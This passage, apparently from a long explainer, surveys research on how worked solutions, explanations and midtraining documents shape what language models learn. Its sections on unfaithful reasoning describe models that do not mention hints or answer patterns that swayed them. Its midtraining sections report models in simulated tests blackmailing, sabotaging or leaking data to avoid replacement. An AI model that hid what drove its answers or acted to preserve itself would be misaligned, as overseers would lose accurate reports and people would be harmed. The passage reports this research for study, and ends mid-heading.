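Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning could in principle overwrite what the model already knows. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long maths solutions. The solutions came from a *reasoning model*, a model trained to write lengthy working before it answers, with checks and changes of approach along the way. The researchers then repeated the training with damaged solutions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of maths problems:

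| Training solutions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Correct | 66.3 |
| All ending in a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 50%, 70% or 100% of digits randomised | 64.2, 62.0, 2.7 |
| 33%, 67% or 100% of steps shuffled | 62.3, 57.2, 56.1 |
| 33%, 67% or 100% of steps deleted | 62.3, 53.5, 49.5 |
| 33%, 67% or 100% of steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 63.7, 52.0, 44.5 |

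Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the solutions matters and the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The models learned the structure so thoroughly that they reproduced its faults. After training on shuffled steps, over 92% of answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. After training on replaced steps, a model might write "Case 2" without having given a Case 1.

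The figures support a weaker conclusion than the paper's. Fine-tuning on correct solutions added only 9.6 points, so corrupting the solutions could remove only that much benefit. Using solutions with wrong answers removed a third of that gain and randomising 70% of the digits removed 45%, while replacing a third of the steps removed only 27%. Whether content or structure seems to matter more therefore depends on how much of each the researchers corrupted.

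Some of these differences are also too small to interpret. One of the four tests has 30 problems and counts for a quarter of the average, so a single problem changes the average by 0.8 points. The alterations also don't cleanly separate structure from content. For example, a step from another solution disrupts the order of the argument, but it may also bring geometry into a counting question.

Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, found that removing part of a solution can even help. They cut a stretch from the middle of long solutions, about 20% of the text overall, and fine-tuned three models on what was left. For comparison, they also trained on the start or the end alone. Average accuracy on three tests, two of maths and one of science, was:

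| Model | Whole solution | Start and end | Start only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 73.5 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 65.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.0 | 60.0 | 58.2 | 52.7 |

Trimming produces small gains of one to two points for all three models. The middle of a long solution often contains repeated checks and abandoned approaches. In a separate test without fine-tuning, Hwang and colleagues deleted part of a finished solution and had a model write the answer again. The new answer stayed closest to the original when the deleted part came from the middle.

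Differences in what was deleted may explain why this result differs from that of Li's team, who found that deleting steps did harm. Li's team removed at least a third of the steps at random, which leaves gaps throughout the argument. Hwang's team made one cut in the part with the most repetition. A model can do without a passage that repeats what the rest of the solution contains, but this doesn't mean the rest is unimportant.

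### Why wrong steps can still help

Both text-davinci-002 and Qwen could solve many of the test problems before they saw any worked solutions, so damaged solutions had to disrupt a skill they already had, which is harder than failing to teach a new one. Wang's team makes this point about their own results. They think worked solutions mainly show the model what sort of text to write, and that the ability to reason comes from earlier training.

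The kind of error also matters. Each of the eight invalid solutions was wrong in a different way, so they shared no alternative method, and the model could learn from them only that some steps should come before the answer. The flipped labels in the experiments by Wei and colleagues were wrong in a consistent way, and text-davinci-002 followed them most of the time. The tasks and the numbers of examples were different, but the results suggest that models are better at ignoring unrelated errors than errors that follow a rule.

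Random digits are scattered errors of this kind, and a short calculation suggests why 70% of them did so little harm. If an original digit has a 30% chance of surviving and a replacement can be any of ten digits, the training text contains the right digit with probability

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.37,$$

and each wrong digit with probability 0.07. The right digit is still more than five times as likely as any other, so a model that learned these probabilities perfectly and then wrote the most likely digit would make no errors. When the researchers replaced every digit, all ten became equally likely and accuracy fell to 2.7%, far below that of the model without fine-tuning. Content mattered a great deal once no trace of the right content was left.

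A long solution that ends in a wrong answer can also have many valid steps and only one mistake near the end. To find out how much a model depends on valid steps, a researcher would have to count the invalid ones, because a wrong final answer doesn't show how many there are.

Existing skill can't explain everything, however. In 2025, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and co-workers trained models to find paths through mazes, using examples that included steps from a standard search program. The models were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mazes. Those trained on steps from a different maze did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

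This may be because the models learned the task from the correct paths at the end of each example and used the intermediate text as extra room for computation. Each irrelevant passage was also internally coherent, unlike the mixtures of steps that badly hurt Qwen's performance. The result shows that a model can benefit from writing steps that don't describe how it solved the problem. However, the task was artificial, and the final answers in training were always correct.

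A more direct test would use worked solutions that consistently apply an unusual method, such as rounding down after every step, followed by new problems on which rounding down changes the answer. A model that rounds down on these problems must have followed the steps in the solutions rather than the method it already knew. Most of the experiments above included no such problems, because the damaged solutions did not define a usable method.

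### Do written reasons name the deciding feature?

If a model can write steps that don't affect its answer, the reasons it gives may not identify the feature it used. A user who reads "approved because the screen was cracked" could think the damage decided the answer when the model relied on the card payment. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it correctly identifies what influenced the answer.

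Two simpler properties of a reason are easier to check: whether it is true to the input and whether it supports the answer. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) measured both with short puzzles. In one, the model reads facts such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", along with some distracting ones, and has to say who hangs out with a student.

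When text-davinci-001 answered first and explained afterwards, its explanation supported its answer 95% of the time but was true to the text only 52% of the time. When it explained first, the explanation was true to the text 73% of the time and supported the answer 65% of the time. The more capable text-davinci-002, explaining first, gave explanations that were true to the text 92% of the time and supported the answer 85% of the time. In the answer-first runs with text-davinci-001, whether the explanation was true matched whether the answer was right in about 90% of cases, so a false explanation can still be a useful warning that the answer is wrong.

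A model's stated reasoning can pass both checks and still not reflect how the model reached its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and co-authors showed this with a prompt in which the correct option in every demonstration was "(A)", so a model could match the demonstrations either by working out each answer or by always choosing the first option. Models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions where it was wrong. They justified "(A)" from the content of the question and did not mention that the answer had always been "(A)" in the demonstrations.

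The model may have left out the answer's position without any intent to conceal it. The worked solutions in the prompt all reasoned from the content of the question and never mentioned position, so a model that copies their form will also leave it out, whatever role position played in its answer. Worked solutions can therefore teach a shortcut along with a way of writing that doesn't reveal it.

Reasoning models write far more before they answer, so they have more opportunity to mention what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-authors tested whether they do by giving them questions with hints about the answer. When a hint led a model to switch to the hinted answer, the model's reasoning often did not mention the hint. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), Wenshuo Wang cites evidence that reasoning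 models sometimes settle on an answer before writing much of their reasoning.

### Reasons as a guide to other answers

Even an incomplete explanation might help a reader predict what the model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* with yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?". A judge saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to an altered version. In the second round, the judge also saw the model's explanation.

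Explanations improved the predictions of both people and language models. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points with a weaker language model as the judge and by about 15 with a stronger one. On average, reasoning written before the answer helped slightly less than a justification written afterwards.

A second paper by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), got a different result with questions about Wikipedia passages. The judge had to predict a model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written afterwards raised it by 3 to 4.

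Reasoning by Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama's own answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information that applied to all the models, such as what the passage contained.

In one of the paper's examples, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage did not mention such an office. Any careful reader would predict from this that the model would decline to answer. Better predictions show that the reasoning is informative, but the information may be about the task rather than about how the model decided.

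### Training a model to report the effect of a hint

Developers could train models to give accurate reasons for their answers instead of relying on the reasons that models happen to write. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling*. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and recorded the model's answer with and without it. They then trained the model to say how its answer would change if the hint were removed. If the model had answered "A" with the hint and "B" without it, the correct reply was that its answer would change to B.

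This training has a built-in problem. It changes the weights, so it can also change how the model responds to hints, and the recorded replies then describe a model that no longer exists. To limit this, the researchers minimised a loss with two parts:

$$L = -\log p(e \mid q) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over the training examples. In the first part, q is the question about the hint, e is the recorded reply, and p is the probability that the model gives to it. The second part keeps the model's answers y to ordinary inputs x close to those of the original model, p₀. KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalises the gap.

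The model's behaviour still shifted somewhat, and so did its replies. Where the old and new behaviour called for different replies, the model described its new behaviour 79% of the time, although every reply in its training data described the old one. The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct and the cue was whether the story was in the first person. It was 63% when the model's refusals depended on the role the user claimed to have. When the researchers left out the second part of the loss, the replies fitted the old behaviour better.

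The researchers also copied internal states between pairs of questions, as in the patching experiments described earlier. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the reply about the hint in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. For the model trained without the second part of the loss, the correlation was 0.53. This suggests that the trained model bases its reply partly on the same internal information that determines its answer, rather than only repeating a learned phrase.

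The skill extended to behaviour that the researchers had never taught the model to explain. While the model was learning to explain its answers to ordinary questions, they also trained it to give particular answers to nonsense questions. It then correctly reported the effect of a hint for 90.5% of the nonsense questions.

It is less clear when the method works. Guo and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of the training replies and found that the effect disappeared when 60% or fewer matched the model's current behaviour. Yet training on replies recorded from a Llama model, which agreed with Qwen's own on only 53% of examples, still worked, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. They also report evidence against their explanation from a test with different learning rates, so agreement between the replies and the model's behaviour is probably not the only factor.

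The main limitation for someone looking for shortcuts is that the question names the cue. The model only has to report whether that cue changed its answer, not search its input for whatever mattered. An auditor who has not noticed that every answer in a prompt is "(A)" would not know to ask about it. Each model also learned about only one kind of cue, so it is unknown whether broader training would produce a model that can report on any cue.

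### What a written reason can prove

Wang's position paper is about models that explain *human* decisions, but one of its arguments applies here. A system that predicts choices well and gives convincing reasons for them may consist of one part that predicts and a separate part that writes the reasons. For example, the refund shop could use one program that approves every refund on a card purchase, and another that takes each decision and writes the most sensible justification for it. For a cracked kettle bought by card, the second program would write "approved because the item was damaged". The kettle was damaged, and damage is a good reason for a refund, but the first program approved the refund only because the customer paid by card.

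A model's written reason is still useful evidence. If the model mentions the crack in a kettle without prompting, it must have picked up the damage from the customer's letter, so failing to recognise damage is not a good explanation for a wrong decision on that request. If the reason is false, the user has grounds to distrust the answer.

A model's stated reason is weak evidence of which feature decided its answer if the model would usually give that reason anyway. In an invented example, an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to base approvals on damage or on payment. Because the rationales it learned from nearly always mentioned damage, the model cites damage in 95% of approvals if it uses damage and in 80% if it uses payment. Reading "approved because the item was damaged" therefore multiplies the odds that the model uses damage by only 0.95/0.80 ≈ 1.2, which raises the probability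 from 50% to 54%.

If the model instead writes "approved because the customer paid by card", the odds that it uses the payment rule increase by a factor of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and the probability of that rule rises to 80%. The training examples gave the model no reason to write this, so it is much stronger evidence than the expected justification about damage. A hundred more justifications that cite damage may add little, because a model that has learned to cite damage will do so whichever feature it uses to decide.

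Changing only the payment method in the request is a better test because it does not depend on what the model writes. If the decision changes, the payment method influenced it, even if the model gave damage as its reason.

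## Do stated reasons change what is learned from the same examples?

Suppose two trainees study the same refund file, which fits both the damage rule and the card rule. The manager has told one that the shop refunds damaged goods because the law requires it, and the other that the shop refunds only card payments because its till can't return cash. The first trainee should then refund a cracked kettle bought with cash, and the second should refuse. Examples that fit both rules can't change the relative odds of the two rules, so adding more of these examples won't remove the preference that the manager's explanation created.

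Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, distinguish two ways an explanation can help a model. It can supply information the model lacks, or it can specify the task more fully and so indicate which of several possible solutions is right. Either can raise accuracy, so to isolate the second, a researcher has to keep the examples fixed, vary the reasons and test on conflict cases.

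### Explaining an agent's choices

Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, studied this question with agents that learned by trial and error. Each agent moved around a simple two-dimensional room with four objects and earned a reward for touching the odd one out. In training, that object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by using any of the three. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture, while the fourth had no unique feature.

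Some agents also had to predict short explanations during training, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". The explanations for any one agent mentioned only one of the three features. All the agents earned rewards in the same way, and none received explanations in the test. The table gives the percentage of test choices that followed each feature:

| Feature | No explanations | Explanations about this feature |
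|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4 | 95.5 |
| Shape | 24.2 | 87.5 |
| Texture | 15.4 | 86.2 |

Without explanations, the agents mostly chose by colour, the easiest of the three features to learn. Explanations about texture raised the share of choices based on texture from 15.4% to 86.2%. The explanations had about the same length and form for each feature, so the difference must come from which feature they described.

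It is less clear that the agents learned *why* they had earned a reward. To predict the word "striped", a network has to represent texture, and that alone might make texture easier to use. But Lampinen and colleagues found that teaching some agents to recognise the features through a separate task, such as finding the red object, did not help them find the odd one out, which counts against this reading. Explanations chosen at random, regardless of what was in the room, did not help either. Nor did explanations that the agents received as input rather than having to predict, perhaps because an agent can ignore an input more easily. However, these controls used tasks in which only one feature made an object the odd one out, so they don't directly show what happened when three features competed.

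*Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (Lampinen et al., 2022) tested the effect of adding a written explanation after the answer in each example in a prompt. The tests used 40 difficult tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection, and the models answered each new question without writing an explanation first. The explanations improved the results of the largest model, which had 280 billion weights, but not those of smaller ones. They also worked better than the same words in scrambled order, true statements that explained nothing, and explanations taken from other examples, so the benefit depended on the link between an explanation and its example.

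That study measured accuracy, so it can't show whether the explanations changed which feature the model used. In the GPT-3 experiments described earlier, stock explanations about a rival feature roughly doubled text-davinci-002's use of that feature.

### Rationales in ordinary training

Adding rationales to fine-tuning data has had mixed results. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Hase and Bansal found no improvement when models had to produce explanations during training, but some improvement when models could look up past explanations.

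In a larger test, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as topic classification and reading comprehension. A commercial language model wrote a rationale for each training example, given the correct label. Shi, Bian and colleagues then fine-tuned models from the Qwen1.5 family. The smallest, with 0.5 billion weights, averaged 73.4 on five tasks when trained on labels alone, 68.1 when the rationale followed the label, and 61.3 when it had to write the rationale before answering. The model with 7 billion weights showed a similar drop, from 88.5 with labels alone to 80.0 with the rationale first.

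Shi and colleagues attribute much of this to how the loss is calculated. Training normally averages the error over every token, or piece of text, that the model produces. If the label is one token and the rationale is 99, the label accounts for only 1% of the average, and the model mostly learns to write rationales. When the researchers gave the label more weight by averaging the errors on labels and rationales separately and then adding the two, the same rationales helped the smallest model, which scored 77.0, better than with labels alone.

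Rationales also improved the models' performance on kinds of task not seen in training, where they matched models ten times as large. But these results do not show which features the models relied on, because the test sets were not designed to include cases where relevant and incidental features pointed to different answers. When a language model writes a rationale for a known label, it may also name a plausible feature rather than the decisive one.

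### A stated rule as a training signal

*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmbiMath, a small arithmetic test whose training examples fit two rules exactly. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples in which two numbers produce a third. The first number was always 2 less than the answer and the second was always 2 more, as in "13 and 17 give 15", so a model could learn to add 2 to the first number or to subtract 2 from the second. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3.

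The researchers then supplied a sentence stating that the answer depends on the first number and not the second. (In other runs they named the second.) The sentence does not reveal the arithmetic, which the model still has to learn from the examples. They tried several ways of using it, and tested every model without it. The table gives the percentage of conflict cases that the model answered by the intended rule:

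| Training | First number intended | Second number intended |
|---|---|---|
| Examples alone | 65.3 | 34.7 |
| Right sentence before each example | 54.2 | 51.6 |
| Both sentences before each example, with an instruction to follow the right one | 77.9 | 77.4 |
| Three versions of each example (alone, right sentence, wrong sentence), all trained towards the answer | 60.0 | 84.2 |
| The same three versions, with training *away* from the answer after the wrong sentence | 96.3 | 100.0 |

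Simply putting the right sentence in front of the examples did little. The model could still fit the examples as easily with either rule, so it didn't have to use the sentence. When the test also included the sentence, the scores in that row rose to 76.0 and 81.1. The model had partly learned to follow the rule when the sentence was present, but not without it.

The method in the last row minimises

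$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-),$$

where L₀ is the error on the example alone, L₊ is the error when the right sentence comes first, and L₋ is the error when the wrong one does. The weight λ sets how much the sentences matter, and γ was 0.1. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model *worse* at producing the answer after the wrong sentence. A plausible reason why this helps is that the wrong sentence leads the model to calculate from the wrong number, so penalising the result weakens that calculation in general. Gao and colleagues say that they do not have a full explanation.

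On a harder version of the task, they also tried writing out the rule as a rationale for every example. A model that learned to imitate these rationales gave the answer the intended rule required 0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for examples alone and 61.6% for the new method, which used a training signal that ruled out the other solution.

The gains on realistic data were smaller. In one task, medical cases came with an early suggested diagnosis, which was right in 70% of the training cases that had one. On test cases where the suggestion was misleading, the method raised accuracy from 37.0% to 45.2%, still far below the 68.2% the same model achieved without suggestions. On the half of the HANS test where word overlap gives the wrong answer, it raised Llama's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.5% and a Qwen model's from 45.1% to 50.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models relied less on the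 shortcut but had hardly learned to do the task without it. The method also requires someone to know the misleading rule in advance and write it down.

### Two reasons for liking cream cheese

The sentence in AmbiMath names the decisive feature without saying why it matters. AI developers often want to give the reasons too. They write long documents about how a model should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and then train the model on conversations that show the behaviour. Any set of conversations fits many possible values, and developers hope that a model given the reasons will learn the intended values.

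Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by adding a stage, called *midtraining*, between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, a model learns to predict many artificial documents that discuss what it values and why. In their simplest experiment, they midtrained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a fondness for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the model expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

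The two copies generalised differently. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results were averages over four training runs.

Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed less of either value, so the conversations had an effect even though they fitted both values equally well. One possible explanation, based on Bayes' rule, is that the documents leave a model uncertain whether their claims describe how it should act, and matching examples are evidence that they do. Similarly, demonstrations made a doubtful description more valuable in the calculations by Nguyen and co-authors.

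The documents contained more than reasons, though. The dataset published with *Model Spec Midtraining* includes a product review, supposedly written by Llama, of a Californian cheese. A model could learn from such a text by imitating it as well as by understanding the value behind it.

### Reasons and misbehaving agents

In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues used a simulated company in which a model handles email. The model discovers that the company may replace it and has an opportunity to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The training conversations looked nothing like this, since they were single exchanges without any tools. The midtraining documents gave reasons for not clinging to one's own survival or goals, including why good ends may not justify harmful means and some ideas from Buddhist philosophy about impermanence. The table gives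 the percentage of cases in which each model misbehaved:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 68 | 54 |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then conversations | 5 | 7 |

The middle row is a strong comparison because its conversations also contain reasons. Documents followed by conversations did better even when the researchers left the written reasoning out of the conversations. Neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the combination. A reply under the online version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, apparently by one of its authors, says that these tests started from models that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas the cheese experiment started from a base model.

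The advantage shrank as the number of conversations grew. The researchers kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many conversations for the same result, not counting the documents themselves. But with the most conversations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, provided the conversations contained written reasoning. Both versions then almost never misbehaved, so a harder test might still show a difference between them. The researchers ran this comparison only once per setting.

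Li and colleagues tested whether the reasons themselves mattered or just the extra detail. They wrote three versions of the documents' source text around the same five rules. One contained the rules alone, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third added detailed sub-rules of about the same total length as the reasons. Reasons and sub-rules both reduced misbehaviour. Reasons had a clearer advantage over sub-rules on one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A good part of the benefit therefore came from saying more about the rules, and some came specifically from explaining them.

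### Did the reasons improve Claude, or the better responses?

Anthropic reported a similar effect in its own models the same month. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that, in fictional tests, resorted to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in 22% of cases on average.

They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant always behaved correctly. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an instruction added to the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training and again kept only the responses with correct behaviour. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%. The result was similar when all the datasets had the same number of examples.

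The assistant resisted the temptation in every example of both datasets, so something else in the responses must have caused the different results. Kutasov and colleagues think it was the ethical reasoning, but the responses also differed in other ways. The best instruction told the model to be transparent, oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to people. In one of the published examples, the response written with this instruction discusses the assistant's obligations and proposes to document an unfair decision and raise it through proper channels. The response written without it mostly analyses what the situation means for the assistant's goals. A model trained on the first kind of response might have learned the reasons, the deference or the habit of looking for a legitimate alternative.

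Reasons can also carry over to a different kind of situation. In another dataset, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data gave a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, as did training on about 85 million tokens of situations resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of safety tests. It had learned little about what to do when its own goals were at stake, so it must have applied something more general.

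The researchers made this dataset in several steps, then tried leaving some of them out. When they skipped Claude's revision of the users' questions, the rate was 2%, which could be due to chance. When they skipped its revision of the answers to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. The unrevised answers came from a prompt that already encouraged responses in line with the constitution, so they probably contained some ethical reasoning too. If so, including reasons was not enough, and their quality or exact content mattered a great deal.

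The evidence therefore supports the claim that training on correct behaviour alone works poorly more strongly than the claim that the missing element was reasons. To separate the effect of reasons from the effect of response quality, a researcher could train models on equally good responses that give different reasons for the same action, such as the harm to the victim or the risk of getting caught, and then test whether the models behave differently when nobody could find out. The cheese experiment used this design, but for much simpler behaviour.

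### Why did OpenAI find so little?

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, before both of these reports, had a much less encouraging result. The researchers took a model similar in size to o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and trained two copies of it on about 340 million tokens of documents about fictional AI systems. The AI chose well in one copy's documents and badly in the other's, and both sets explained why it had rejected the alternative. A third copy skipped this stage. The researchers then trained all three copies in reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

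Opposite reasons led to nearly the same behaviour. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still differed slightly in the expected order. On most of the tests with open conversations, the copy that had read about badly behaved AI did about as well as the one that had read about well-behaved AI, and both did at least as well as the third copy. On tests with agents, all three had about the same average.

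Differences in design could explain this. In the cheese and email experiments, the documents were about the model itself, and the later conversations showed it acting on the values the documents described. OpenAI used stories about other AI systems and deliberately left out safety training, so no later examples called for the behaviour in the stories. Li and colleagues also found that documents alone had far less effect than documents followed by examples. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which adapts their method to Gemini 3 Flash, likewise credits the fine-tuning on conversations with making the new traits robust.

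Matching examples can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues cut a model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training it on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, followed only by general conversations. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless behaviour the documents had described, whereas OpenAI's rewarded right answers in mathematics and working code. Later training probably preserves a value when it gives the model chances to act on that value. Nobody has yet tested this by training models on the same documents and then comparing the two kinds of reinforcement learning.

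### How little it takes to override a reason

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), an outside group, then tested midtraining with examples that fit either of two motives exactly. In their paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, a model assigns crews to trading voyages in an invented world. It can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter meant to share the work fairly, for instance by giving priority to a crew with fewer voyages that year. The group trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents that described one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments for which both motives led to the same choice.

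On conflict cases, the model followed the charter 90% of the time if its documents had been about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time if its documents had been about profit. This confirms the cheese result with a much larger model and a sharper test.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2%, with ones where the charter and profit conflicted and the cheapest crew was the right answer. The model that had read about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. When the 164 assignments favoured the charter instead, the other model's preference for the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%. The charter is harder to apply than a comparison of prices, which may be why the assignments favouring it had a smaller effect.

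Baines and colleagues present this as a weakness of midtraining, and it is one for a developer whose data contains a few bad examples. But an ideal learner would do the same, because only the 164 conflict cases are informative and they all favor profit. In the refund shop, three such cases were enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1. Explanations can change what a model learns when the examples are ambiguous, but we shouldn't expect them to outweigh clear examples.

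The change was also hard to see in conversation. The version that followed the charter 90% of the time and the version that followed it 13% of the time were similarly accurate about its rules and similarly likely to endorse it.

Two further experiments tested how well the documents could make up for missing examples. In one, the documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, but the fine-tuning assignments demonstrated only five. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated documents. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with descriptions, so some of the benefit attributed to reasons may come from demonstrations included with them. This is a harder test than asking a model to extend a principle such as thrift,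 because the charter's rules are rather arbitrary and a model could hardly derive one from the others.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, again with assignments on which the motives agreed. In a version of Gemma 4 that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents had raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points over the control when training used demonstrations. With reinforcement learning, the difference was 8 points, and the model usually chose the cheapest crew. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition.

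## What training makes models rely on the decisive feature?

In the voyage experiments, 164 conflict cases were enough to change which motive a model followed, so adding conflict cases is the obvious way to correct a shortcut. But to write them, a trainer has to know which features have been occurring together and what the right answer is when those features conflict. Some other methods require knowing the incidental feature, others require knowing the decisive feature, and a few require neither.

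### When the trainer knows the incidental feature

Suppose the shop's manager knows that payment shouldn't matter, and that 5% of the requests in the file are exceptions to the card rule, half of each mixed kind. Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which every request counts equally, so the exceptions have little weight. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (GroupDRO), which Shiori Sagawa and co-authors adapted to large neural networks in 2020, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

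$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i).$$

θ is the model's parameters, g is one of the four groups, n_g is the group's size and ℓ is the loss on one example. Each group has its own weight. At every step, the trainer multiplies this weight by exp(ηL), where L is the group's average loss and η sets the speed, and then rescales the four weights to add up to 1. If a model gives the card rule's answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is about 0.1 on each large group and 2.3 on each small one. If the group weights start out equal and η is 1, a single step gives the small groups, which hold the exceptions, 90% of the total weight.

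A training method from Sagawa and co-authors improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task. Harutyunyan and colleagues used this kind of training for the classifier that protected the worst group in their comparison.

GroupDRO fails when a large network memorises the exceptions, because every group's training loss then approaches zero and no group is left with a high loss to reduce. Sagawa and co-authors got their gains by combining GroupDRO with either a stronger penalty on large weights or early stopping. The method also needs the incidental feature recorded for every training example, and examples in every group. In the original refund file, two of the four groups are empty, so GroupDRO can't help.

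A trainer who knows which feature is incidental may be able to vary it by collecting more data. This matters in robotics, where large training collections combine datasets recorded by separate teams, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In one test from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three robot policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three went to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different dataset in the collection.

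Xing and colleagues measure how closely the task u and the camera viewpoint v go together by

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)},$$

where I is the number of bits that one reveals about the other and H is the number of bits needed to specify each. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, this equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the datasets, also in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the viewpoint settles the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. The viewpoint still reveals which dataset an example came from, but no longer which of its four tasks the robot should do.

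Researchers fine-tuned π₀, a pretrained robot model, and tested it on a real robot arm. The first training set paired one camera position with one object and a second position with another. When they swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often did the task that had been paired with the camera position in training. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised success on the swapped pairings to 75%. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other position instead raised it from 20% to 55%.

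Adding the third object created no demonstrations in which the instruction and the camera position conflicted for the first two. A policy could have followed the instruction for the third object and the camera position for the others, and still fitted every demonstration. Apparently, following the instruction throughout was easier for the model to learn. The data did not guarantee this fortunate result, and the physical tests were small.

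More variety in an incidental feature can also make performance worse. It helps only when the feature varies independently of the decisive one. In one simulation, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the model could use the added viewpoints to identify the task.

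### Asking for the unwanted trait

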